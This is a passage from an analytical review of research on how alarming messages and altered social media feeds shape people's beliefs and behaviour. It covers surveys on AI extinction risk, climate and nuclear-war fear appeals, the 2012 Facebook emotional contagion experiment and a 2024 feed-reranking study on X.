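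Neither test had a control group, so the results may reflect demand effects, which are changes in people's answers caused by guessing what the researchers hope to find. Someone who estimates the chance of extinction, reads an article about it and immediately estimates it again can easily guess the study's purpose. Some will raise their estimate to be helpful, or because repeating it would make them seem inattentive. Hoes and Gilardi reduced this pressure by comparing people who read different headlines. Their participants had no earlier answer to revise, but those who had just read five headlines about catastrophe could still guess what the study was about.

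Researchers could reduce demand effects further by asking participants again weeks later, in a survey that appeared unrelated. This would also show how long the change lasts, which the Observatory did not measure in either test. Its report on the first test cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Nobody has checked whether that applies here, but if it does, the rise of 6.8 points would shrink to about 3.4.

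### An evening at Harvard

People at a public talk have chosen to attend, which creates a different problem. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares co-wrote the book with Yudkowsky and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a 35-minute conversation that included counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

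Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, although 61% of people did not change their answer. A third raised their estimate and 7% lowered it.

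The audience was already far from typical. In 2023, the median AI researcher gave 5% in answer to a similar question that didn't assume development would be unimpeded. People who attend a weekday evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may be unusually open to its argument, or may already have accepted it. This self-selection makes the measured change a poor guide to how a random newspaper reader would respond, even if it is accurate for this audience.

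Forty people in the room answered the first survey but not the second, which added another source of selection. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Kestin and Soares report that their data were 3,734 times more likely if upward changes outnumbered downward ones than if the two were equally common. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't address self-selection or the social pressure that Kestin and Soares acknowledge.

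The most useful finding may be that people who had heard less about the subject raised their estimates more. Among the 15 who had heard only a little, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This pattern is some evidence that people were responding to arguments they had not heard before, since social pressure would presumably affect everyone equally unless newcomers are easier to sway. It also suggests that a first wave of extinction coverage could change more minds than later ones.

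### Whether extinction moves people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

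Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with concrete harms that people can connect to their own lives.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because it forces people to choose. But one message must rank last even if every message would move people to act, so the scores can't show whether a message about extinction works better than no message, or whether it puts people off. The scores also measure only what people find compelling, and many who pick a message in a survey would never sign the petition. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can lower the whole theme's score, as happened with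 mental health.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate the speed of exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. A simpler possibility is that people prefer to act on harms they consider likely, and so put jobs ahead of extinction. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones.

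Two of the study's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to engage the public on AI risk, one for the agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations. They write as members of the AI safety community and want public pressure for regulation. Their commitment makes the result more credible in one respect, because warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. But the result also supports the campaign strategy they recommend, so an independent replication would be valuable.

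That strategy is relevant to the claim that extinction talk uses up policy time. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that many rules would address both current harms and catastrophic risks. For example, public anger over chatbots that harm children could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks. When one law covers both dangers, policymakers don't have to take time from one to work on the other. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that such campaigns could instead lead to narrow measures, such as age limits for chatbots, which would do little to prevent an AI catastrophe.

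## Experiments with alarming messages about climate change and nuclear war

Alarming messages about climate change and nuclear war seldom raise people's average level of doubt about the danger, and they can make people more willing to talk about it or oppose it. There is much less evidence that they lead people to do anything that takes effort. Critics worry that people may refuse to believe a message that is too frightening, or may believe it and give up.

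### Whether dire warnings increase doubt

The best-known evidence that alarming messages can reduce belief in global warming comes from *Apocalypse Soon?*, which the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2011. They started from the idea that many people need to see the world as just, orderly and stable. News that global warming will ruin the lives of people who did nothing to deserve it threatens that view, and they can protect that view by doubting the news.

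The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes two experiments. In one, 97 students at Berkeley reported how sceptical they were about global warming and how far they agreed with statements such as "justice always prevails over injustice". They then read a news article that began with facts from the United Nations climate panel. For half the students, the article ended with apocalyptic consequences, and for the other half, with possible solutions, such as technology for cutting emissions. Readers of the dire ending became more sceptical, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. Readers of the hopeful ending were more open to believing in global warming and had more faith that science could solve the problem.

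The two endings differed in both how frightening they were and whether they offered a solution, so either difference could explain the gap between the groups. No group read only the opening facts, so the experiment could not show whether the dire ending itself made people more sceptical.

The other experiment is weaker evidence, because all 45 participants saw the same dire video, in which global warming puts children in danger. Only the word puzzle they did beforehand differed. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest unscrambled sentences with the opposite message. After the video, the first group was more sceptical about global warming and less willing to cut their own emissions. This fits Feinberg and Willer's explanation, but it can't show that alarm lowers belief,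 since nobody saw a calmer video. With about 22 people in each group, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.85 standard deviations or larger. When studies this small detect an effect, they tend to overestimate its size.

If the just-world explanation is right, stories about human extinction should provoke a lot of disbelief, because extinction would kill the innocent along with everyone else. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction from AI had the opposite effect on average.

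### A gloomy message in 63 countries

A far larger experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), found no such fall in average belief. It compared eleven ways of encouraging people to act on climate change. The analysis covered 59,440 people in 63 countries, with roughly 5,000 for each method and for a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

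One method used a "doom and gloom" message. Participants rated how hopeful, anxious, scared, angry or helpless they felt about climate change, read a text with pictures, and then rated their feelings again. The text said that climate change was happening faster than scientists had thought. It told readers who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface", and that today's young adults could live to see far worse. All participants then answered the same questions and could do an optional task that paid for real trees.

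| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Result for the gloomy message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Accuracy of four statements, such as "Climate change poses a serious threat to humanity" (0–100) | No fall on average. The best of the eleven methods added 2.3 points |
| Policy support | Agreement with nine policies, such as higher carbon taxes (0–100) | No fall on average, but a fall among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. The best method added 2.6 points |
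| Sharing | Willingness to post a fact about climate change on social media | 12.1% more sharing, the largest gain of any method |
| Tree planting | Pages of a tedious number-checking task completed, up to eight | Fewer pages than the control group |

Belief in climate change already averaged 85.7 out of 100, so it had little room to rise. The result is therefore better evidence on whether gloomy messages make people doubt climate change than on how much such messages can convince them. It also doesn't show how likely people think collapse is, since someone can agree that climate change seriously threatens humanity and still expect civilisation to survive it.

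The fall in policy support among doubters is the closest match to Feinberg and Willer's finding, but becoming less supportive of the remedies is different from becoming less convinced of the problem. Gloomy messaging made even people who generally did not believe in climate change more willing to share the post.

That post said that giving up meat and dairy for two meals out of three could cut the emissions from a person's food by 60%, and called this "an easy way to fight" climate change. Frightened participants were thus more willing to share a message that offered a solution and was not itself alarming. The figure leaves out the third of the sample who did not use social media, and it measures only what people said they would do.

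The tree-planting task was harder. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to plant one tree for each completed page, for a total of 333,333 trees. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that a message about overwhelming danger may make planting a few trees feel futile, in which case alarm would have led to resignation.

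Tiredness is at least as good an explanation for the reduced planting as gloom. The four methods that appeared to reduce planting were also the ones that took longest, and people who had already spent several minutes on a task may simply have wanted to finish. Two of the four were not gloomy. One invited people to work together, and the other asked them to write to a child about what they had done for the planet. When the researchers adjusted for time, five other methods seemed to increase planting, but the gloomy message was not among them.

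The experiment may also have missed some of the people who reacted by avoiding the subject. The researchers excluded 29% of the 83,927 people who completed the study because those people failed an attention check or did not correctly complete a practice version of the tree task. One attention check came near the end, so if gloom made some people stop reading carefully, the analysis would have excluded them. The researchers also measured everything in a single sitting, so the experiment can't show whether any of the effects lasted.

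### A film about nuclear war

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Of the households watching television at that hour, 62% had it on. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) recall in *Before and after the day after* that many people expected the film to turn the public against the arms race.

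Several opinion polls seemed to show that the film *The Day After* had changed little, but they had mostly asked about government policy. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, also asked about feelings, expectations and plans. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. After the film, respondents thought more about nuclear war, rated their chances of surviving one as lower and were less inclined to want to survive. They also had less confidence that their own political actions could help prevent a war. Schofield and Pavelchak called these reactions "depressive in nature".

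Yet people were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in activities against nuclear war, and the increase was clearest among those who had watched. People can evidently become more pessimistic about their influence and, at the same time, more willing to use it. A survey that measured only hopelessness or only intentions would have missed one of these changes. Neither measure would show whether anyone later joined a march or wrote to a politician.

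It is less clear whether the film made nuclear war seem more likely. Schofield and Pavelchak report that estimates of its probability changed. But Powell, in a master's thesis on the period, concludes that the public saw nuclear war as no more imminent than before, despite the film and a simultaneous campaign about nuclear winter. People may have learned that a war would be worse than they had thought, but not come to expect one any sooner.

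Many of the changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute partly to the controversy around it. If they are right, coverage of a frightening film can have some of the same effects as the film, and the date of the first interview matters. Crossen and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the same evening. This design rules out most other events as causes of any change, but it would miss any effect the publicity had already had.

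With a longer gap between interviews, other news could affect the answers. Three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe. Changes among non-viewers could reflect such news as well as the film's publicity. Viewers had also chosen to watch, so differences between them and non-viewers may not be due to the film.

### One minute of nuclear winter

Random assignment avoids these problems. In January 2023 Paul Ingram of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk surveyed 3,000 people, half British and half American, about a fictional Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. Half of each national group first answered questions about nuclear winter, the global cooling and famine that could follow if soot from burning cities blocked the sun. They then had a minute to look at two infographics based on a 2022 study, which estimated that a full-scale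 war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people within three years. The infographics came with a note that scientists disagree about the scale.

In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023), all participants read two invented news reports in which Russia set off three Hiroshima-sized weapons and killed at least 15,000 people. They then rated five possible responses, and the study reports how many supported a nuclear strike on Russia.

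| Group | Saw the infographics | Did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (750 in each group) | 135 (18.0%) | 157 (20.9%) | 2.9 points |
| United States (750 in each group) | 131 (17.5%) | 158 (21.1%) | 3.6 points |
| Both countries | 266 (17.7%) | 315 (21.0%) | 3.3 points |

The report describes its figures as statistically significant, but a standard test gives P = 0.15 for Britain and 0.08 for the United States. Only the difference for the two countries combined passes the usual threshold (P = 0.02), and the true effect could plausibly be between 0.4 and 6 points. The infographics probably reduced support for retaliation, though perhaps only slightly.

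Ingram gives more prominence to voters for the parties then in power, among whom support was about a third lower in the group that saw the infographics. Among Democrats, it was 15.8% in that group and 24.6% in the group that did not see them. The infographics group had 30 fewer Democrats in favour but only 27 fewer Americans in favour overall, so the infographics did not reduce support among other Americans. Ingram also divided the sample by sex and age, so one large difference could easily be due to chance. The Democratic result is strong enough to be worth testing again, but it is a poor summary of the experiment.

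The possible responses also included sanctions, more military aid and a ceasefire ultimatum, so people alarmed by nuclear winter could reject one course without accepting that nothing could be done. The experiment measured what people wanted their government to do, not how likely they thought a nuclear war was. It also can't separate the effect of fear from the effect of new information. Only 3% of the British participants and 8% of the Americans said they had a good understanding of nuclear winter from recent media, so the infographics gave many of them new facts about what a strike might lead to.

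### The dispute over fear appeals

Health researchers have argued for decades about fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by describing the harm they will suffer if they ignore a recommendation. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts how Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described in 1953 the ways such messages can fail. Frightened people may stop paying attention, turn against whoever is warning them, or forget the message and play down the danger.

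Later theories specify when this should happen. A frightened person considers whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they are able to do it (self-efficacy). If they believe both, they act to reduce the danger. Otherwise they can only reduce the fear, by avoiding the subject or dismissing the warning. On this view, the worst message is terrifying and offers no feasible response.

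*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), a meta-analysis, supports this view. It combines the results of six earlier experiments, the only ones found that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people did. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). The paper concludes that campaigners should use threatening messages only if a pilot study shows that the campaign makes people feel able to act.

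Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 248 samples with 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better with a statement about efficacy but had some effect without one, and the researchers found no circumstances in which the appeals backfired.

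Both reviews found that a frightening message is more effective when it also tells people what they can do. They differ on whether the message has any effect without this advice, and so do individual experiments in the larger review. In work by Duke and colleagues, the threat had an effect of 0.41 on its own and 0.67 alongside a statement about self-efficacy. Wong and Cappella found an effect of 0.81 when efficacy was high and none when it was low (−0.01).

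The reviews also use different measures of success. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score for each sample. The results were consistent when they analysed the three separately, but other reviews show that researchers rarely measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles and reports that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference. Researchers measured fear in only 71 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples, so their review is good evidence about the effects of frightening messages but much weaker evidence about the effects of feeling afraid.

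The climate and nuclear results do not fully support either side. People who saw *The Day After* felt less able to influence events, but their intentions to act rose, contrary to the avoidance theory. The tree-planting result is hard for the optimists to explain. Participants had read that planting trees is one of the best ways to combat climate change and had completed a practice page, so they had an effective action that they knew they could perform. The gloomy message still did not make them plant more trees, though it did increase sharing of a post, which took almost no effort.

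### From personal health to shared dangers

The average effect of 0.29 in health research is a poor predictor of how people respond to news about collapse or extinction, because individuals have much less control over these risks. A vaccine protects the person who gets it even if others don't, but a family that cut its emissions to zero would not noticeably change the climate, and no private citizen can prevent a nuclear war. People may correctly judge that their own action makes little difference, and a reassuring sentence at the end of an article won't change that. An article could more honestly describe what many people can achieve together, but readers would then have to believe that others will join in.

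Unlike most news stories, fear appeals also recommend an action, and researchers can check whether people took it. A report that scientists fear a catastrophe usually recommends nothing, so it most resembles the messages without an efficacy statement, which had weaker effects. Fear appeals also worked better for actions that people take once, such as getting vaccinated, than for habits they have to keep up, so they may be better at getting people to sign a petition than at sustaining years of political pressure.

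Accepting a climate warning also often means supporting policies that a person already opposes, whereas smokers can accept a warning about their lungs without changing their views on taxes or regulation. This political difference may be why the gloomy message reduced policy support among people who doubted climate change.

Fear appeals that stress the audience's personal risk also tend to work better, and a danger to the whole world may feel less personal. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested messages about AI, with existential risk ranking below jobs and children. Tannenbaum and colleagues include a 1965 experiment by a different Powell, which compared messages about a threat to the listener, the listener's family or the nation. The threat to the family changed attitudes in the intended direction (0.84), the threat to the listener had the opposite effect (−0.52),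 and the threat to the nation had almost none (0.01). Each comparison involved fewer than thirty men, so this is only weak evidence that people respond more to danger facing their families than to danger facing their country.

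## The Facebook emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook left some emotional posts out of hundreds of thousands of users' feeds. Users who saw fewer positive posts from friends used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones in their own posts. Users who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) presented this as evidence of emotional contagion, the passing of an emotional state from one person to another. Critics have since disputed the experiment's ethics and whether it measured emotion at all.

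### How the experiment worked

The experiment included 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Facebook already used a ranking algorithm to choose which of their friends' posts they saw. From 11 to 18 January, Facebook also withheld some posts because of their emotional content.

Kramer and colleagues ran two experiments in parallel, one on positive posts and one on negative posts. In the first, each time a user loaded the feed, the system left out each positive post with a probability between 10% and 90%, fixed for each user based on their ID number. The second did the same with negative posts. A missing post stayed on the page of the friend who wrote it and could appear the next time the user loaded the feed.

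A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) classified the posts, so no researcher read them. It counted a post as positive if the post contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if the post contained at least one from a list of negative words, so a post could be both.

Removing posts could affect people regardless of the posts' emotional content, so each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. Two control groups were necessary because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% contained a negative one. If a user lost 10% of positive posts, a matching control user lost 4.68% of all posts, compared with 2.24% for negative posts.

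Facebook only removed posts from feeds, but some news reports described a stronger treatment. Boise State Public Radio (2014) reported that one group got mostly positive items and the other mostly negative ones. Even if Facebook had removed 90% of the positive posts from an average feed, at most 39% of the remaining posts would have been negative.

The researchers then measured what percentage of each person's words were positive or negative. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least one status update that week. The four groups together wrote over 122 million words, or about 200 per person.

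### Four small effects

The table shows how each group's word use differed from that of its control group.

| Posts that Facebook reduced | Positive words per 10,000 | Negative words per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 10 fewer (d = 0.02) | 4 more (d = 0.01, printed as 0.001) |
| Negative | 6 more (d = 0.008) | 7 fewer (d = 0.02) |

The largest change was a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the share of words that were positive, or one word in a thousand. The average person wrote about 200 words over the week, so this is roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. If word use followed a bell curve, there would be about a 50.6% chance that a randomly chosen person from the control group used a larger share of positive words than someone who saw fewer positive posts.

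People also wrote less when they saw fewer emotional posts, which Kramer and colleagues call a withdrawal effect. They wrote 3.3% fewer words (six or seven per person) when Facebook reduced positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it reduced negative ones. Reducing positive posts changed how much people wrote far more than it changed their tone.

The withdrawal effect could have biased the comparison of tone, because the analysis covers only people who posted something. If the altered feed stopped some gloomy or cheerful people from posting at all, the remaining groups would no longer be fully comparable. It is reassuring that the groups' language had not differed significantly in the week before the experiment, but the effects are so small that even a slight imbalance could matter.

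### Errors in the printed figures

Two of the article's statistics appear to be wrong. The article gives P < 0.003 and a t-value of 2.19 for the rise in positive words when Facebook reduced negative posts. A t-value measures an effect's size relative to its statistical uncertainty, and in a sample this large, 2.19 corresponds to P = 0.03. A strict adjustment for testing four effects would require P below 0.0125, so this result would fail and the other three would pass.

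The other error is in the effect size for the rise in negative words when Facebook reduced positive posts. The article prints a Cohen's d of 0.001, but it should be about 0.01. With two groups of equal size, Cohen's d is about twice the t-value divided by the square root of the number of people, and here the t-value was 2.71 with about 310,000 people. The same formula reproduces the other three printed effect sizes. Kramer and colleagues later use 0.001 as their example of a tiny effect that still matters, so they understate the smallest effect they report.

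The figures for the withdrawal effect are also hard to reconcile. The groups were about the same size, yet the article reports stronger statistical evidence for the 0.3% fall than for the 3.3% fall. These problems don't affect the two main results, the fall in positive words when users saw fewer positive posts and the fall in negative words when they saw fewer negative ones. Both results have t-values above 5, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

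### Whether effects this small matter

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni considered the effects negligible in practice, and in *In defense of Facebook* he compared the largest of them to a treatment that made American men a twentieth of an inch taller on average. Pew Research Center's *Facebook’s experiment causes a lot of fuss for little result* (2014) noted that trivial differences become statistically significant in an enormous sample. An experiment needs about 40,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.02, and Facebook had nearly four times as many.

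Kramer and colleagues gave two reasons to take the effects seriously. One was that they had changed people's feeds only minimally, while many other things in daily life affect how people feel. The claim that the change was minimal is more plausible than the omission rates suggest, because people load their feeds many times a day and a post left out once could appear later. The analysis gave more weight to people who lost more posts, so if the omission probabilities were evenly spread between 10% and 90%, the weighted average was about 60%. With an independent 60% chance of omission each time, a user still had a 78% chance of seeing a post that was due to appear three times.

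Their other reason was scale, since Facebook had so many users that even an effect size of 0.001 would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. This is a fair argument that the total effect isn't zero, but it doesn't show that the total matters. It isn't obvious that a hundred thousand people are worse off because each wrote one gloomier word, though a hundred people would be if they became depressed. The article reports only averages, which could hide strong reactions among a few vulnerable users.

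### Whether words reveal feelings

A more serious problem is that Kramer and colleagues inferred users' emotions from word counts instead of asking them how they felt. They cited earlier research in which LIWC scores correlated with measures of well-being. In *Emotion in Social Media*, Panger (2017) examined the studies they cited and found little support for using LIWC this way. In one of them, LIWC could not distinguish groups expressing negative emotion from groups expressing neutral emotion.

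Word counting also works poorly on short texts, as the psychologist John Grohol argued in Smithsonian Magazine. A few misread words make little difference in a long essay, but a complete status update can be as short as "not happy today", which word counting treats as positive because it contains "happy".

In four later studies, reported in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) compared young adults' Facebook posts with the feelings they reported throughout the day. The reported feelings and the emotion words in the posts did not predict each other. Human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were did predict how people felt, so posts evidently contain information about feelings that a word count misses.

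Panger found something similar among 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users. People's own ratings of the emotions in their posts had a low to moderate correlation with their emotions in daily life, but the correlation disappeared when LIWC rated the posts.

The experiment compared large groups, so random errors in classifying individual posts mostly cancel out in the averages. That is a good reason to believe that the change in wording was real. But averaging can't remove an error that pushes a whole group in one direction, such as a tendency to write more soberly when friends sound sad.

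If word counts barely measure mood, a tiny effect on words doesn't show that the effect on mood was tiny. Panger describes a study in which the significant correlations between LIWC scores and people's emotions were only 0.1 to 0.2. If the altered feeds changed people's words only by changing their mood, and mood affects words that weakly, a change of 0.02 standard deviations in words would imply a change of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in mood, which psychologists would call small but not negligible. If people changed their words for other reasons, their mood may not have changed at all. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, so it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of the effect on mood.

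### Matching a friend's tone

People may adjust their tone to suit others without feeling the same way. Yarkoni imagines someone who plans to post about a wonderful day at the beach, then sees that an acquaintance's father has died. The person may decide not to post, out of tact rather than sadness. The observed effects were so small that a few such decisions could account for them.

Kramer and colleagues argued that mimicry alone could not explain their results. If people had simply copied what they saw, removing negative posts should have reduced only the number of negative words they wrote, but it also increased the number of positive ones.

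Panger replied that removing one kind of post raises the other's share of the feed. Suppose an average feed of 1,000 posts has 468 positive, 224 negative and 308 neutral ones. If Facebook removes half the positive posts, 766 remain and the negative share rises from 22% to 29%. Someone who copies the general tone of the feed will use fewer positive words and more negative ones, as the users did.

This reply depends on how many posts contained both kinds of word, a number Kramer told Panger he did not know. If positive and negative words appeared in posts independently of each other, about 10.5% of posts would contain both. Removing positive posts would then remove the same proportion of negative posts, leaving the negative share of the feed unchanged. Panger's explanation therefore works only if the overlap was smaller than that. But Kramer and colleagues never explained why contagion would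 produce the opposite-emotion effect and mimicry would not.

People could write more positively because they feel worse. Facebook ran the experiment partly to test a worry that friends' good news makes people feel bad about their own lives, according to Kramer's explanation in Fortune (2014). Kramer and colleagues concluded that positive posts have the opposite effect. But Panger cites research in which people who envied their friends' posts were more likely to respond with flattering posts about themselves, and a word count would misclassify their envy as happiness.

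Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Digital Emotion Contagion* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2020) defines contagion as people's expressions of emotion becoming more like those of others. The Facebook experiment is good evidence of contagion in that sense, but weak evidence that one person's feelings passed to another.

### Rain in other cities

*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) also found contagion between friends, but used the weather as a natural experiment instead of altering anyone's feed. Friends often write in a similar mood, but this could be because similar people become friends or because friends attend the same events. Rain in one city affects the moods of people who live there, and is not plausibly caused by the moods of their friends elsewhere.

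The researchers, including Kramer, studied English-speaking Facebook users in the 100 largest American cities on 1,180 days between January 2009 and March 2012. They first measured how rain affected posts in the city where it fell. An average rainy day reduced the number of positive posts by 1.19% and increased the number of negative ones by 1.16%. They then measured how much the posts of friends in other cities, where it was dry that day, changed along with the changes rain had caused.

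Each extra positive post led to 1.75 more positive posts among the writer's friends, and each extra negative post led to 1.29 more negative ones. A rainy day in New York produced about 1,500 extra negative posts in the city and about 700 among friends elsewhere.

These numbers are totals across all of a person's friends, so they look much larger than those in the Facebook experiment. For someone with 200 friends, 1.29 extra posts is about one for every 155 friends. Both studies are therefore consistent with a very small effect on each individual.

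The method works only if rain in one city affects people in another solely through their friends' posts. But rain could also delay their flights or spoil a match they watch on television. Coviello and colleagues made two checks that reduce the concern about other explanations. Future rain had no significant effect on friends' current posts, as expected if the method works. The estimates also barely changed when the researchers accounted for posts about the weather, so friends were not merely joining in conversations about rain. However, the researchers also used LIWC, so their study shares the Facebook experiment's main weakness. It supports the claim that emotional language spreads between friends, but does not show that feelings do.

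### Friends' posts and the news

Kramer and colleagues found no negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than equally strong good news. Reducing positive posts affected positive words about as much as reducing negative posts affected negative words (P = 0.72 for the difference). They argued that people reacting to news in their friends' posts would have responded more strongly to bad news, and inferred from the similar effects that people were responding to their friends' emotions.

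This finding seems to conflict with Robertson and colleagues' headline research, in which negative words were associated with more clicks and positive words with fewer. But clicking on a stranger's headline is different from choosing words for one's friends, and the much larger study of 398 news platforms found no average advantage for negative headlines.

The Facebook data may also contain a negativity bias that the researchers' test missed. Positive posts were about twice as common as negative ones, so removing the same proportion of each meant removing about twice as many positive posts. If the two effects were equally large, removing one negative post had about twice as much effect as removing one positive post. This comparison is rough because the two effects were measured using different words. In the rain study, by contrast, positive posts spread more than negative ones.

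The experiment is indirect evidence about beliefs in collapse or extinction. Facebook altered what people saw from friends, not from news outlets. The researchers also did not ask users how likely they thought any future event was, and someone could write a little more gloomily for a week without changing what they expect of the future. LIWC would have classed a post about fear of nuclear war and a complaint about an awful haircut as equally negative.

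### Consent and later research

Facebook did not tell users about the experiment or let them opt out. The article described their acceptance of the company's Data Use Policy as informed consent. EPIC, an American privacy group, pointed out that the September 2011 version of the policy did not mention research. Facebook added the word in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Vincent (2014) reported in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* that the company replied that its policy had given it permission with or without the word.

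Two of the three authors were at Cornell University, whose ethics board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. In July 2014 the journal published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which Verma, the editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, was not obliged to follow the American rules on research with human subjects, and that the editors had thought it appropriate to publish the paper. But Verma was concerned that the data collection might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Verma did not question the results.

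Yarkoni defended the experiment by arguing that large websites constantly test changes on their users, usually to make money, and that Facebook had at least published its findings. In a follow-up, *In defense of In Defense of Facebook* (2014), Yarkoni admitted to having wrongly assumed that most people knew about such tests. Yarkoni also noted that ethics boards can waive consent when the risk is minimal and the research would otherwise be impractical. The board that approved the rain study waived consent. But that study did not change what users saw, so its waiver is a weak precedent for an experiment meant to influence them.

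Yarkoni predicted that the outcry would lead companies to hide their experiments rather than stop them. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, a textbook account of the case, reports that some researchers think this happened. It adds that the debate may have helped bring about an ethical review process at Facebook. Outsiders can't easily check how many unpublished experiments a company runs.

Some academics avoided manipulating feeds. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, cited the ethical concerns and instead observed what a random sample of Twitter users saw and wrote during a week in September 2014. Observation avoids the consent problem but makes it harder to rule out other causes. Other researchers recruit volunteers and ask them directly how they feel, as Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) did with 664 people in *Social Media Toxicity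 and Mental Health*. Volunteers may differ from other users, and the samples are much smaller. An experiment that splits 664 people into two equal groups can reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, ten times the largest effect Facebook found.

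## Later experiments that changed people's feeds

Since the 2012 Facebook study, researchers have run feed experiments with people who agreed to take part, and have asked them how they felt instead of counting words in their posts. Changing a feed can affect some of people's political opinions and how they feel while they scroll, usually by small amounts. No published feed experiment seems to have asked users how likely they think collapse or extinction is.

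### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

People who see fewer hostile political posts on X (formerly Twitter) feel less angry and sad as they scroll, and slightly warmer towards the party they oppose. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this without X's cooperation in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), and *Science* published the final version in November 2025.

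The researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a server before the participant saw it. A language model there picked out the political posts and checked each one for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. About a tenth of the posts that participants normally saw met this standard.

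The 1,256 people who finished the study were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. They took part for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, but the researchers altered feeds only in the last seven days.

Piccardi and colleagues ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts so far down the feed that participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it took hostile posts that agreed with a participant's politics from other participants' feeds and added them to that person's feed, which raised exposure to hostile posts by 23%.

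People occasionally rated their emotions from 0 to 100 in short surveys that appeared in the feed. Anger was 5.1 points lower among people who saw fewer hostile posts and 5.1 points higher among those who saw more. Sadness was 3.7 points lower in the first group and 4.4 points higher in the second. Neither change to the feed had a detectable effect on how calm or excited people felt. The day after each experiment ended, warmth towards the opposing party was 2.1 points higher among people who had seen fewer hostile posts and 2.5 points lower among those who had seen more. The researchers compare these differences to about three years of change in American partisan hostility.

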